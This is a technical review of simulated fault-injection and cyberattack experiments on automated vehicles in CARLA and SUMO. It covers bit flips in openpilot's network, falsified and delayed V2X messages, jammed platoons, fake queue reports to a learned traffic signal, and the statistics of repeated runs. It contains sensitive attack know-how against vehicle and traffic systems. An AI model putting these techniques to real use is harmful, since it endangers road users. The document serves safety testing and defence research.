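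The closed-loop tests used openpilot 0.8.9 and CARLA 0.9.11. STAFI's full method had 400 runs, 20 for each combination of four traffic scenarios and five fault types. One comparison method flipped two random bits anywhere in the network. The others flipped the sign bits of two weights picked at random from the 20 or 50 highest-ranked. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome and leaves out the top-50 method, which caused no collisions.

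| Moment | Bits | Too close | Out of lane | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | none (golden runs) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| random | random | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| random | top 20 weights | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| random | STAFI | 31 | 68 | 21.5 | 59 |
| hazard analysis | random | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| hazard analysis | top 20 weights | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| hazard analysis | STAFI | 42.25 | 76 | 24.5 | 61 |

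Zhao and colleagues report that STAFI finds 29.56 times as many hazardous faults as the best comparison method. This figure matches the sum of STAFI's two hazard rates, 118.25, divided by the comparison method's 4. The calculation counts a run twice if the vehicle both gets too close and leaves its lane, and it includes the 1% of lane departures that occur without any fault. The difference in collisions is just as clear and does not depend on this calculation.

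The choice of bits accounts for most of the effect. STAFI's bits caused side collisions in 59% of runs with random timing and in 61% when hazard analysis set the timing. A changed weight stays in memory, so a fault that starts too early is probably still there when the situation becomes dangerous.

Zhao and colleagues state that all the comparison methods flip only sign bits, while STAFI can also flip exponent bits. Part of STAFI's advantage may therefore come from the type of bit it flips rather than its search. Flipping random exponent bits in the top 20 weights would be a fairer comparison.

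Steering faults became dangerous the fastest. Flips that steered the vehicle right produced a hazard after 1.32 seconds on average and a collision after 2.93. A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react, as in the 2022 experiments, would have less than half a second left to prevent the collision.

The researchers also tested openpilot 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network and 16-bit weights. In two scenarios with 20 runs each, STAFI's acceleration flips caused forward collisions in 27.5% of runs, while sign flips in the top 50 weights caused none. The weakness is therefore not limited to the older network, although 40 runs are too few to measure it precisely.

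### Estimating a rate or finding failures

If P(f) is the probability that fault f occurs and h(f) the probability that it then causes a hazard, the overall hazard rate per run is

p = Σ P(f)·h(f).

Random sampling can estimate this rate. The experimenter draws faults with probabilities P(f), runs the simulator and counts the hazards. The estimate holds only for those probabilities. For example, the hardware tests by Yuan and Kurdahi suggest that about 3% of overtaking attempts in that scenario will fail if the camera loses 1% of its frames, and about 45% if it loses 10%. A sample may also contain no rare hazards, even when they are possible.

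Targeted search looks for faults with a high h(f) and ignores P(f). STAFI's side-collision rate of 61% is the share of runs that ended in a side collision after the program had chosen which bits to flip and when, so it is not the probability that a random bit flip causes a crash. Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate of over 53 billion possible double-bit flips in such a system. If all were equally likely, fewer than one in 53 billion double-bit flips would hit any particular pair. Adding up the probabilities of the pairs STAFI found would not give the total risk, because the sum would leave out any harmful pairs the search missed.

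DriveFI comes closer to measuring a failure rate because it checks every fault on its list, but its figure of one hazard in about 640 faults would be a failure rate only if all those faults were equally likely. Many of them set a variable to its highest or lowest possible value, and there is no evidence that real faults do so as often as the list does. A targeted search is more useful for finding and repairing weaknesses, but estimating how often a vehicle will fail requires random sampling and measured fault rates.

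## Measuring the effects on traffic with SUMO

When a fault or an attack makes one vehicle brake, the vehicles behind it have to react, and SUMO can simulate how the disturbance spreads through thousands of vehicles. SUMO has no camera images to alter, so experimenters usually falsify radio messages or the numbers that a vehicle's control function uses.

### One step of a SUMO attack run

TraCI, the Traffic Control Interface, lets an outside program read and change a running SUMO simulation. In *Assessment of Cyberattack Detection-Isolation Algorithm for CAV Platoons Using SUMO*, Ghosh and Roy (2025) used TraCI to control a line of 12 vehicles on a 600-metre ring road. Every 0.05 seconds, their program read each vehicle's position, speed and acceleration, calculated a new speed for each of the 11 followers and sent it back to SUMO. All the data the vehicles would exchange by radio passed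 through this program, so changing a value there had the same effect as a false message.

For a single follower, the loop looks like this:

```
start SUMO with a 0.1 s step; load roads, routes and seed
switch off the follower's safe-speed check    # optional, see below

repeat until the run ends:
    true    = positions and speeds of both vehicles    # TraCI read
    message = copy of the leader's position and speed
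    if the attack is on:
        message.speed = false value                    # falsification
    wanted  = follow(message, follower's own state)    # decision
    set the follower's speed to wanted                 # TraCI command
    log true, message and wanted
    advance SUMO by one step
```

The false value exists only in the copied message. SUMO keeps the leader's true speed, which the experimenter needs to measure real gaps and collisions. If radio range, delay or lost messages matter, the experimenter adds a network simulator such as OMNeT++ or ns-3, which calculates whether and when each message arrives.

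An attack can also change a setting instead of a measurement. Ghosh and Roy sent the eighth vehicle's controller a false signal that switched it from motorway to city driving, which raised its target headway from 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. At 25 metres per second, this increases the gap from 12.5 to 32.5 metres. The vehicle fell so far back that it lost contact with the one ahead, and cooperative control disengaged in it and in the vehicles behind it. Eventually the whole line began to halt. The ring contributed to this because the last follower on a closed loop is also in front of the leader.

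### How a false speed removes a safe gap

SUMO's default car-following rule, the Krauss model, lets a vehicle drive at speed v only if

vτ + v²/2b ≤ g + v_l²/2b,

where g is the gap to the vehicle ahead, v_l that vehicle's speed, τ the follower's reaction time and b the rate at which both can brake. The left side is the distance the follower needs to stop. The right side is the distance available if the vehicle ahead starts braking now. The highest speed that meets the condition is

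v_safe = −bτ + √(b²τ² + v_l² + 2bg).

*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) records a case that shows how strongly a following vehicle's behaviour depends on v_l. A stationary car reported a speed of 46.19 metres per second. The vehicle behind it was rolling at 0.57 metres per second, and its following function used the false report to request a speed of 18 metres per second. Two seconds later it hit the stationary car at 6.57 metres per second. If it accelerated evenly, the initial gap was about 7 metres.

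With that gap, b = 4.5 and τ = 1, the Krauss formula gives a safe speed of 4.6 metres per second for a stationary car ahead, and this speed falls as the gap closes. With the false speed, the formula gives almost 43 metres per second. The car-following function in the experiment may have used another formula, but any rule that relies on the reported speed will produce a similar error.

This collision would not have happened in an ordinary SUMO run, because SUMO checks each requested speed against the vehicles' true positions and speeds and lowers it if it is unsafe. Gaber and colleagues switched this check off for a vehicle whenever one of its message-based functions was in control.

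With the check on, the simulator effectively gives the vehicle a perfect sensor, so a run without collisions does not show that the attack is harmless. With the check off, the vehicle has no radar, camera or emergency brake to contradict the message. A collision then shows only that the receiving function would cause a crash if nothing else in the vehicle intervened. A more realistic test would keep the check off but add a simulated radar with limited range and some measurement error, or an emergency brake that acts when the time to collision becomes too short.

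### Faults in car-following and lane-changing

Some experiments alter the parameters of SUMO's driving rules instead of the messages. *SUFI* (Maleki and Sangchoolie, 2021) did this in 283,840 runs, using SUMO's models of lane-changing, adaptive cruise control, and cooperative adaptive cruise control, which also uses messages from other vehicles. Ten vehicles drove on a three-lane road 750 metres long. The target vehicle was stuck behind a slower one, and a third vehicle occupied the lane to the target's left. In the golden run, with no parameters altered, the target stayed in its lane.

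Each fault began between 11 and 21 seconds into the run and lasted either one time step or until the end. Maleki and Sangchoolie called a run severe if any vehicle braked harder than 5 metres per second squared, a definition that includes all collisions. The table gives the percentage of severe runs. The last column covers runs in which the target vehicle no longer changed lanes to make room for others.

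| Altered parameter | Fault | One step | Until the end | Until the end, not cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-change assertiveness | wrong value | 64.9 | 64.8 | 84.8 |
| Lane-change assertiveness | one flipped bit | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Lane-change assertiveness | two flipped bits | 3.8 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Willingness to overtake on the right | wrong value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaction time | wrong value | 0 | 14.6 | 12.7 |
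| Error in perceived gap and speed | wrong value | 0 | 0.1 | 99.0 |

SUMO divides the gap a vehicle requires for a lane change by the vehicle's assertiveness, which is normally 1. The experiment raised this value to as much as 1,000, which shrinks a required gap of 20 metres to 2 centimetres. The target vehicle then cut into the next lane, and the vehicle already there had to brake. A single time step is enough to start a lane change, which probably explains why brief faults did as much harm as lasting ones. Most bit flips hardly changed the value, but one turned it into infinity and crashed the simulator.

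The last row shows how much a result can depend on one setting. The perceived gap in these runs was

perceived gap = true gap × (1 + 0.75e),

where e ranged from 1 to 100. Even the smallest error made a gap of 20 metres look like 35. With cooperation on, only two of 2,000 lasting faults were severe, but with it off, 1,980 were. Maleki and Sangchoolie conclude that cooperation could seriously endanger safety. Their figures support this for reaction time and flipped bits, but for the two faults that did the most harm, severe results were more common without cooperation.

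About four-fifths of the runs combined two faults. Wrong assertiveness values in the first three seconds of the injection period caused no severe results on their own. When the follower's reaction time changed at the same moment, 60% of runs had severe results. However, Maleki and Sangchoolie report no runs in which only the follower's reaction time changed, so that fault may have caused most of the severe results by itself.

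### Delayed and jammed messages in a platoon

A platoon is a line of vehicles that drive close together and coordinate their speeds by radio. In *ComFASE*, Malik, Maleki and colleagues (2022) simulated an attack on a four-vehicle platoon using SUMO, OMNeT++ and two extensions for vehicle communication. The leader sped up and slowed down in a regular cycle of about five seconds, and each vehicle sent a message every 0.1 seconds. The attack delayed all messages to and from the second vehicle.

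The experiments combined 25 start times, 15 delays from 0.2 to 3 seconds and 30 attack durations from 1 to 30 seconds, for 11,250 runs. Of these, 5,923 (52.6%) ended in a collision. Another 25 runs represented denial of service. Their delay was 60 seconds, the length of the simulation, so no message sent during the attack arrived. All 25 ended in a collision.

Attacks that began while the platoon was accelerating were the most dangerous. The followers kept acting on old acceleration data after the leader had begun to slow down. Delays above 2.2 seconds were all about equally harmful, possibly because a delay of 2.5 seconds equals half the leader's cycle. With that delay, a message that reports full acceleration arrives when the leader is braking hardest.

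The second vehicle caused 65.4% of the collisions in the delay runs by driving into the leader. The third and fourth vehicles caused the rest, although the attack targeted only the second vehicle's radio. Recording only the target vehicle would have missed more than a third of the collisions.

The choice of controller makes a large difference. *A Security Benchmarking Approach for Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Applications* (Malik, Sangchoolie and Karlsson, 2025) used ComFASE to jam the radio channel with noise and compared four platoon controllers, with 3,575 runs for each controller. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome. "Hard braking" means braking at more than 5 metres per second squared without a collision.

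| Controller | Gap to the vehicle ahead | Collision | Hard braking | Total severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | fixed | 41.3 | 0 | 41.3 |
| Flatbed | fixed | 34.6 | 14.7 | 49.3 |
| Ploeg | grows with speed | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Consensus | grows with speed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Malik and colleagues call P1 the most vulnerable controller. P1 was the most vulnerable to collisions, but Flatbed had more severe outcomes overall because its vehicles often braked hard to avoid a crash. A P1 vehicle that loses contact keeps following the last command it received, so jamming that starts during acceleration leaves it accelerating.

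The two groups of controllers also kept different distances. A fixed gap of 5 metres at 100 kilometres per hour is a headway of only 0.18 seconds. Part of the advantage of Ploeg and Consensus may come from their larger gaps, which reduce the number of vehicles a road can carry. A comparison at equal gaps would separate the effect of the gap from that of the controller. Physical tests are needed to show whether real jamming would disrupt the radio in the same way.

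### 76 attacks in the same traffic

Gaber and colleagues tested a much larger set of attacks in mixed traffic. Their framework extends VaN3Twin, a platform that links SUMO with the network simulator ns-3. The framework contains 76 attack profiles in nine groups, which include false speeds, replayed messages and nonexistent vehicles. The attacks alter emergency-braking warnings and vehicles' reports about themselves, not the kind of shared perception data that PosePert falsifies.

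The scenario had 1,870 vehicles and lasted one simulated hour. In the attack cases, 374 of them sent false messages. Another 150 reacted to messages using three functions, which follow the vehicle ahead, respond to emergency-braking warnings and avoid collisions at junctions. If several functions output a speed at once, the emergency-braking function had priority, then junction collision avoidance, then vehicle following.

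Gaber and colleagues ran 11 cases: one without attacks, one for each suite and one with all suites combined. They counted a collision as attack-associated if either vehicle was acting on a falsified message at the time.

| Case | Vehicles that acted on false messages | Collisions | Attack-associated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 66 | 0 |
| Position | 11 | 74 | 1 |
| Speed | 46 | 105 | 17 |
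| Acceleration | 52 | 62 | 3 |
| Heading | 34 | 75 | 0 |
| Vehicle dimensions | 49 | 66 | 0 |
| Replay | 58 | 61 | 0 |
| Flooding | 69 | 65 | 0 |
| False identities and ghost vehicles | 48 | 76 | 7 |
| Attacks on specific safety functions | 20 | 60 | 1 |
| All suites combined | 42 | 66 | 7 |

Even without an attack there were 66 collisions, which is a high baseline. Some of them probably come from the test set-up, because the 150 reacting vehicles drove without SUMO's safe-speed check in this case too and normally received only one message per second from each neighbour. A run with the check switched on for all vehicles would show how many do.

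False speeds had the clearest effect, with 39 more collisions than the baseline. Only 17 were attack-associated, so the other 22 were either indirect effects or chance. Chance differences might be fairly large, since the case with heading attacks had nine more collisions than the baseline although none was attack-associated. Each case ran only once, with the same scenario and fixed random seeds, so the variation in these counts is unknown.

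The combined case mixed all the attacks and caused no increase in collisions, but it did not test each attack at full strength, because the number of attackers stayed at 374. If they were spread evenly over the 76 profiles, each profile had about five attackers, and roughly 34 vehicles would have sent false speeds, compared with all 374 in the speed case.

Gaber and colleagues counted as a near-collision each encounter in which the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds. They recorded 794 without an attack, 859 in the combined case and 861 with false vehicle dimensions. Both attack cases had the same number of collisions as the baseline but about 8% more near-collisions.

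They also traced how one false message affected a second vehicle. At 1,357.36 seconds, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating at 1.9 metres per second squared. Vehicle A received the message, requested a speed of 1.16 metres per second and began to move. Less than a second after the false report, vehicle B received A's broadcast of its real movement, requested 2.79 metres per second and began to move too.

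A filter that rejects false messages could not have protected B directly, because B received a true message. Experimenters can find such chains only if the vehicles react during the run. If experimenters alter a recording afterwards, vehicle A's recorded positions stay the same and it sends no new message.

### Attacks on learned controllers in SUMO

The controllers in the experiments above are rules and formulas written by engineers, not neural networks. Some researchers have attacked learned controllers in SUMO, mostly ones trained by reinforcement learning. These controllers receive numbers, such as the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, instead of images. The attacker changes the numbers so that the learned policy, which turns observations into actions, outputs a different action.

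Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, attacked policies that had learned to turn left across oncoming traffic. At each step t, the policy received

s′ₜ = sₜ + xₜδₜ, with δₜ ≤ ε and Σxₜ ≤ Γ,

where sₜ is the true observation and δₜ the alteration. The switch xₜ is 1 when the attack is on and 0 otherwise, so Γ is the maximum number of attacked steps. Both limits make the attack harder to notice.

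A second reinforcement-learning program acted as the attacker. It received the vehicle's observation, the vehicle's intended action and the number of attacks left. It decided whether to attack and which action to provoke, and a separate method calculated the alteration. In most tested cases, the attacks caused collisions in more than 90% of runs with about three attacked steps.

This is evidence that a learned policy can be fragile at a few critical moments. It is weaker evidence about real attacks, because the attacker can read everything the vehicle observes and slightly alter any of it. A roadside attacker who can falsify only one vehicle's messages would control far fewer of those inputs. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025) also uses SUMO to attack learned driving policies, at a left turn without traffic lights and at a motorway on-ramp. The goal is again a collision between the attacked vehicle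 and another, rather than a wider disturbance.

A learned traffic signal affects every vehicle at its junction. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) attacks a neural network that controls a SUMO model of a junction in Cologne. Vehicles use radio to report the queue length and the first vehicle's waiting time for each of eight lanes. Every ten seconds, the network receives these values and chooses one of eight signal phases.

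The attacker can only add false vehicles to the two lanes of their own approach, up to 20 per lane. The network receives each queue length divided by 40, so the attack can raise the input for a real queue of 4 vehicles from 0.1 to as much as 0.6. The attacker watches the signal, trains a copy of the controller from what is visible on their own approach, and uses the copy to calculate the false values. This copy predicted the signal correctly 79% of the time, compared with 99% for a copy trained on all approaches.

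| Attacker | Average waiting time |
|---|---|
| None | about 5 s |
| Adds random numbers of vehicles | about 10 s |
| Uses the trained copy | about 15–16 s |
| Always reports the longest allowed queue | about 17 s |
| Knows the controller's parameters, same limits | about 17 s |
| Knows the parameters, may alter any value | about 56 s |

Vehicles on the other approaches bore almost all of the extra delay. Saleh and colleagues tested eight traffic seeds, and the attack still worked when they raised or lowered demand by 20%.

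The most effective realistic attack needed no machine learning. An attacker who always reports the longest possible queue does as much damage as one who knows the network's parameters. Saleh and colleagues rightly locate the weakness in the reporting channel. A hand-written rule that gives the longest queue a green light might be vulnerable to the same attack, and testing one at this junction would show how much of the damage is specific to the neural network. A sensor in the road that counts vehicles could also reveal that 20 reported vehicles do not exist.

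The trained copy is useful only for letting the attacker choose between disrupting traffic in general and shortening the wait on their own approach. *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (2021) develops the selfish attack further, with a group of vehicles that learn which false reports reduce their total travel time.

### Networks trained to detect attacks

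Many studies that combine SUMO, attacks and machine learning use SUMO to produce example messages for training or testing an attack detector. In these studies, no learned component drives a vehicle or controls a signal.

*Simulating Malicious Attacks on VANETs for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Cybersecurity* (Iqbal, Ball and colleagues, 2022) presents such a dataset, produced with SUMO and OMNeT++. In one scenario, vehicles stop when an emergency vehicle comes within 100 metres. An attacker records the emergency vehicle's messages and replays them later to clear the road. The dataset's tables record each vehicle's movements and messages, and other researchers can use them to train detectors.

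Comert, Rahman and colleagues (2020), in *Change Point Models for Real-time Cyber Attack Detection in Connected Vehicle Environment*, recorded normal traffic in SUMO and added the attacks afterwards. They tested statistical detectors, not neural networks. One of them, CUSUM, adds up deviations from the normal mean μ:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − K).

It raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold H. If K is half a standard deviation and H is five standard deviations, a steady shift of one standard deviation adds half a standard deviation to C with each reading, so C reaches H after ten readings.

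The detectors were 98% to 100% accurate, but the attacks were easy to detect. In the denial-of-service attack, one vehicle sent 1,000 messages per second while the others sent ten. The false positions were random points within a region, so the vehicle appeared to jump between them. The study added the attacks after the simulation had run, so it cannot show whether an alarm would have prevented a collision or a traffic jam.

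### Linking CARLA and SUMO

To study how a misread image affects traffic, an experimenter can run CARLA and SUMO together. CARLA includes a program that connects them. Both need the same road map, and each vehicle belongs to one simulator, which calculates its movement. The other simulator holds only a copy. One step works as follows:

1. SUMO advances and calculates new positions for its vehicles.
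2. The connecting program moves their copies in CARLA to the same positions.
3. CARLA advances by the same amount of time, moves the vehicle under test and renders its camera images.
4. The program moves that vehicle's copy in SUMO, so that the traffic can react to it at the next step.

CARLA and SUMO have to use the same time step. SUMO's default is one second, so a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second moves 10 metres per step. In CARLA, it would appear to jump that far between images, and a learned tracker might lose it. With steps of 0.05 seconds in both simulators, it moves half a metre at a time. SUMO's traffic reacts to the vehicle under test one step late, but the delay hardly matters with steps this short.

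Which simulator controls each vehicle affects what the experiment can measure. CARLA has to control the vehicle under test because that vehicle needs sensors and realistic physics. SUMO's vehicles are not subject to CARLA's physics, so a collision does not push them aside. SUMO also moves them using the true position of the vehicle under test, normally with their safe-speed check on, so they will rarely hit it even when it stops without warning. Such a run measures delays and hard braking well, but it will underestimate collisions unless the experimenter gives the following vehicles realistic reaction times.

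By default, a SUMO vehicle changes lanes within a single step, so its copy in CARLA jumps about 3 metres sideways from one image to the next. The driving agent may brake because of the jump rather than the attack. SUMO can instead spread a lane change over several seconds, and the golden run should use the same setting as the attacked runs. One of the simulators also has to control the traffic lights in both, or the agent may stop at a red light that is green for the surrounding traffic.

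### From a misled network to a traffic jam

In their January 2024 review, *Overview of Sensing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Technologies and Impact on Traffic Flow*, Li, Zhou and colleagues found that research on sensor attacks concentrated on the attacked vehicle and neglected the surrounding traffic. They proposed connecting traffic simulators such as SUMO to open-source driving software. Later experiments may have filled this gap. The mirror attack by Yahia and colleagues included a rear-end collision, but only one vehicle was following, and the braking vehicle in CARLA used a rule-based agent.

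Li and colleagues also designed three scenarios for future studies but did not run them. In the first, jamming blinds a sensor, and the vehicle holds its speed until the driver takes over. In the second, the vehicle ahead repeatedly disappears from view and reappears. In the third, a false vehicle adds a constant or random error to the measured gap or speed. They note that a real attack does not succeed at every moment, so the simulated attack's success rate should vary during the run.

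An experimenter can use CARLA results in SUMO without running both simulators at once. Suppose repeated CARLA runs show that a patch stops a driving agent in 60% of passes, for 30 seconds each time. The experimenter can then make 60% of the SUMO vehicles that represent this agent stop at the same place for 30 seconds. On a single lane that carries 1,440 vehicles an hour, 12 vehicles arrive during one stop. If each takes up 7.5 metres, the queue is 90 metres long and will block any junction less than 90 metres behind the stopped vehicle.

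This method is much faster than co-simulation, but it assumes that every vehicle responds to the patch independently. In a real queue, the first stopped vehicle may hide the patch from the camera of the vehicle behind it. The second vehicle would then stop only because of the traffic ahead, and might drive on normally once the road clears. Reproducing this requires several camera-equipped agents in CARLA, with SUMO supplying the rest of the traffic.

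## Repeating runs and telling an effect from chance

A claim such as "the patch stops the agent in 60% of passes" takes many runs to establish, because two CARLA runs with the same settings can end differently. An experimenter who compares one attacked run with one golden run may mistake this variation for an effect of the attack.

### Why runs with the same settings differ

The most obvious cause of variation between runs is the traffic, which differs every time unless the experimenter fixes the Traffic Manager's seed. The system under test can also add randomness. A case study in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) tests a program that assigns lifts to passengers. The simulator always behaves the same way, but the program uses a search algorithm with random steps.

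Fixing the seeds does not remove every difference between runs, because CARLA runs on a game engine. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) explain in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* that game developers care more about speed than about exact repetition. Many games use the time it took to draw the last frame as the length of the next physics step, so a busy computer takes longer steps. If the engine treats a vehicle's speed as constant within each step, a vehicle braking from 10 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared needs 10.25 metres to stop with steps of 0.05 seconds, but 10.5 metres with steps of 0.1 seconds. A fixed time step removes this cause of variation.

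Rounding is harder to control. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds the 1 first, but 1 if it does the subtraction first. The error is the same in every run as long as the order stays the same. But graphics cards and multi-core processors split calculations into parallel parts, which may finish in a different order each time.

Such differences start out tiny, but they can grow in closed loop, as a small steering error does. The agent usually corrects them on an open road, but at a junction they can determine whether the agent waits for another car or pulls out in front of it.

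### How much CARLA runs vary

Chance and colleagues simulated a T-junction in CARLA 0.9.6, in synchronous mode with fixed steps of 0.05 seconds. The vehicles and pedestrians followed preset paths, and no learned agent took part. The team repeated each of six scenarios 1,000 times and varied how heavily other programs loaded the computer. The table gives the largest standard deviation in the position of any vehicle or pedestrian at any moment.

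| Scenario | All results | Load up to 75%, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two vehicles collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Vehicle hits pedestrian | 59 cm | practically 0 |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Collisions made later movements much less repeatable. In one scenario, a car that was not in the collision began to deviate about five seconds after it. The CARLA Leaderboard lets a run continue after a collision, so the first collision is probably more repeatable than the infractions that follow it.

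The computer's load can also bias an attack experiment. If the attack uses the same graphics card as the simulator, it raises the load in the attacked runs but not in the golden runs. The experimenter can avoid this by computing the attack in the golden runs too and discarding the altered image.

Chance and colleagues accept a standard deviation of up to 1 centimetre, but this measure can hide rare events. In an early test, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly, while three deviated by more than about 10 centimetres. Three runs in 1,000 that are off by 10 centimetres raise the standard deviation to only about 0.5 centimetres, which is within the limit. An experimenter who repeats a run 100 times has a 74% chance of missing an event this rare.

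Software engineers call a test flaky if it can pass in one run and fail in another although nothing has changed. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) measured this variation with a learned agent, TransFuser++. They cut the Leaderboard's routes into 128 scenarios of about five minutes each and ran each one ten times in CARLA 0.9.10.1. In 40 scenarios (31%), the number of infractions of at least one type varied between runs. Collisions with other vehicles varied most, and collisions with pedestrians did not vary.

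At one four-way junction, the agent passed safely in some runs and got stuck or hit one or more vehicles in others. In another scenario, the vehicle drove through a street barrier in every run, but CARLA's collision count was unreliable, ranging from zero to five.

Osikowicz and colleagues attribute all the variation to the simulator because TransFuser++'s weights do not change while it drives, but the graphics card's calculations could still differ slightly between runs. Giving the agent the same recorded images twice and comparing its outputs would show whether they do. MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, showed no variation in 200 scenarios with a different agent. The 31% applies to an old version of CARLA, and later releases are supposed to repeat traffic more exactly, but *AD²* used the same old version.

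In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) ran randomly generated tests ten times each with three driving programs in CARLA. The table gives the percentage of tests that passed in some runs and failed in others.

| Driving program | Tests | Staying in lane | Distance to vehicles | Distance to fixed objects | Reaching the destination |
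|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's rule-based driver | 1,000 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 16.3 | 4.0 |
| Pylot (modular, with neural networks) | 1,000 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Transfuser (end-to-end) | 100 | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Transfuser's lane-keeping result was unreliable in 40% of tests, but its distance to other vehicles was unreliable in only 4%. An experimenter therefore needs to check how well the chosen outcome repeats rather than rely on a general figure for the simulator.

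Some researchers remove flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky and excludes them from its dataset. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) says there are few other remedies. Removing flaky tests from an attack experiment is a mistake because it makes the agent look more robust than it is. These scenarios are close to the agent's limit, where a weak manipulation is most likely to change the outcome.

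### A procedure for repeated runs

The following steps keep the variation small and measure what remains:

1. Before the first attacked run, write down the outcome measure, the number of runs and the reasons for which a run may be excluded.
2. Fix and record the versions of CARLA, the Leaderboard, the agent and its weights, as well as the graphics card, its driver, the time step and the rendering quality.
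3. Use synchronous mode, keep the computer's load below 75% and reset the simulator before every run. Osikowicz and colleagues found that MetaDrive did not start properly when several scenarios ran in sequence without an explicit reset.
4. Repeat the golden runs with identical settings. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend at least 30 scenarios with ten runs each, which takes 25 hours at five minutes per run.
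5. For every golden run, make an attacked run with the same route, weather and traffic seed.
6. Use many different seeds and routes.
7. Add a third run to each pair, with random noise of the same strength or a random patch of the same size.
8. Report every run, including timeouts and software crashes.

Pairing makes the comparison fairer because both runs start with the same traffic, although the traffic can diverge once the agent's commands differ, even with the same seed. Suppose that in 20 of 30 pairs, both runs give the same result. In nine of the other ten, only the attacked run fails, and in one, only the golden run fails. If the attack had no effect, each of those ten pairs would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as nine to one, in either direction, would then occur about 2% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

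Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test is flaky, in order to save computing time. The classifiers scored 82% to 96% on F1, a measure that counts both missed and false predictions. The classifiers could help an experimenter decide which scenarios to repeat most often, but training them requires many repeated runs in the same set-up.

### Three successes in three trials

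The patch that Wong and colleagues optimised for TCP stopped the vehicle in all three trials. If the true success rate is p, three successes in a row have a probability of p³. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the rate at which this probability is only 2.5%:

p³ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.29.

The interval runs from about 29% to 100%, so the patch might work almost every time or less than a third of the time. Ten successes in ten trials would raise the lower end to 69%, and 30 in 30 would raise it to 88%.

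The evidence that the patch has some effect is much stronger, because TCP never stopped in the nine control trials. If three stops were spread at random among the 12 trials, all three would occur in the trials with the optimised, lighting-adjusted patch only once in 220 times. Both calculations assume that the trials were independent. If the three trials with that patch started from the same position in the same traffic, they were close to being one trial repeated three times.

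### 96 of 120 against 62 of 120

In the experiment by Piazzesi and colleagues, the agent LBC completed 80% of its golden runs and 51.7% of its runs under the HopSkipJump attack, a difference of 28 percentage points. For independent runs, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 · √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂],

where p₁ and p₂ are the completion rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of runs, here 120 each. This gives 28 ± 11, or about 17 to 40 points.

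The runs were not independent, however. Piazzesi and colleagues used the same random seed throughout, so vehicles and pedestrians started in the same places whenever a route was repeated. If a van happened to start where it made a turn easier, it did so in all 30 repeats. Those repeats show how the agent copes with that one arrangement of traffic, and contain little information about others. The results for each route show how much this could matter:

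| Route | Golden runs completed, of 30 | Attacked runs completed, of 30 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town01, one turn | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| Town02, one turn | 26 | 15 | 37 |
| Town01, several turns | 28 | 16 | 40 |
| Town02, several turns | 15 | 4 | 37 |

The attack clearly and substantially reduced LBC's route completion on three routes and had no measurable effect on the fourth, so the average drop of 28 points describes none of them well. To estimate the effect on routes in general, the experimenter should treat each route as a single observation. The four differences then give an interval from about −2 to 58 points. With only four values, this interval is rough, and four routes are too few to predict the average effect elsewhere. With the same computing time, 120 different combinations of route and seed would have given a much better estimate.

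### 66 collisions against 74

Gaber and colleagues counted 66 collisions in their SUMO traffic without an attack and 74 with false positions. If collisions happen independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard deviation of the difference between two such counts is then approximately

√(66 + 74) ≈ 12.

The difference of 8 collisions is less than one standard deviation, so it is no evidence that false positions caused more collisions. The runs with false speeds had 39 more collisions, which is three times the standard deviation of 13 for that comparison. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference.

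Collisions in traffic are often not independent, because one crash can cause another. If every collision came with a second one, the standard deviation for the speed attack would rise from 13 to about 18, and the difference would be only about twice that. Repeating both cases with different seeds would measure the real variation and make the Poisson assumption unnecessary.

All ten attack cases were also compared with a single baseline run. If that run happened to have unusually few collisions, every attack would look more harmful than it is, and readers could mistake similar results across several attacks for independent evidence of harm.

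### Many settings on one route

An experimenter who tries many settings will find patterns even if none of the settings matters. Suppose an agent has a collision in 20% of its runs on a certain route, with or without an attack. In 18 attacked runs with different settings, the chance of at least one collision is 98%. The experimenter might then conclude that the settings in the runs with collisions are dangerous.

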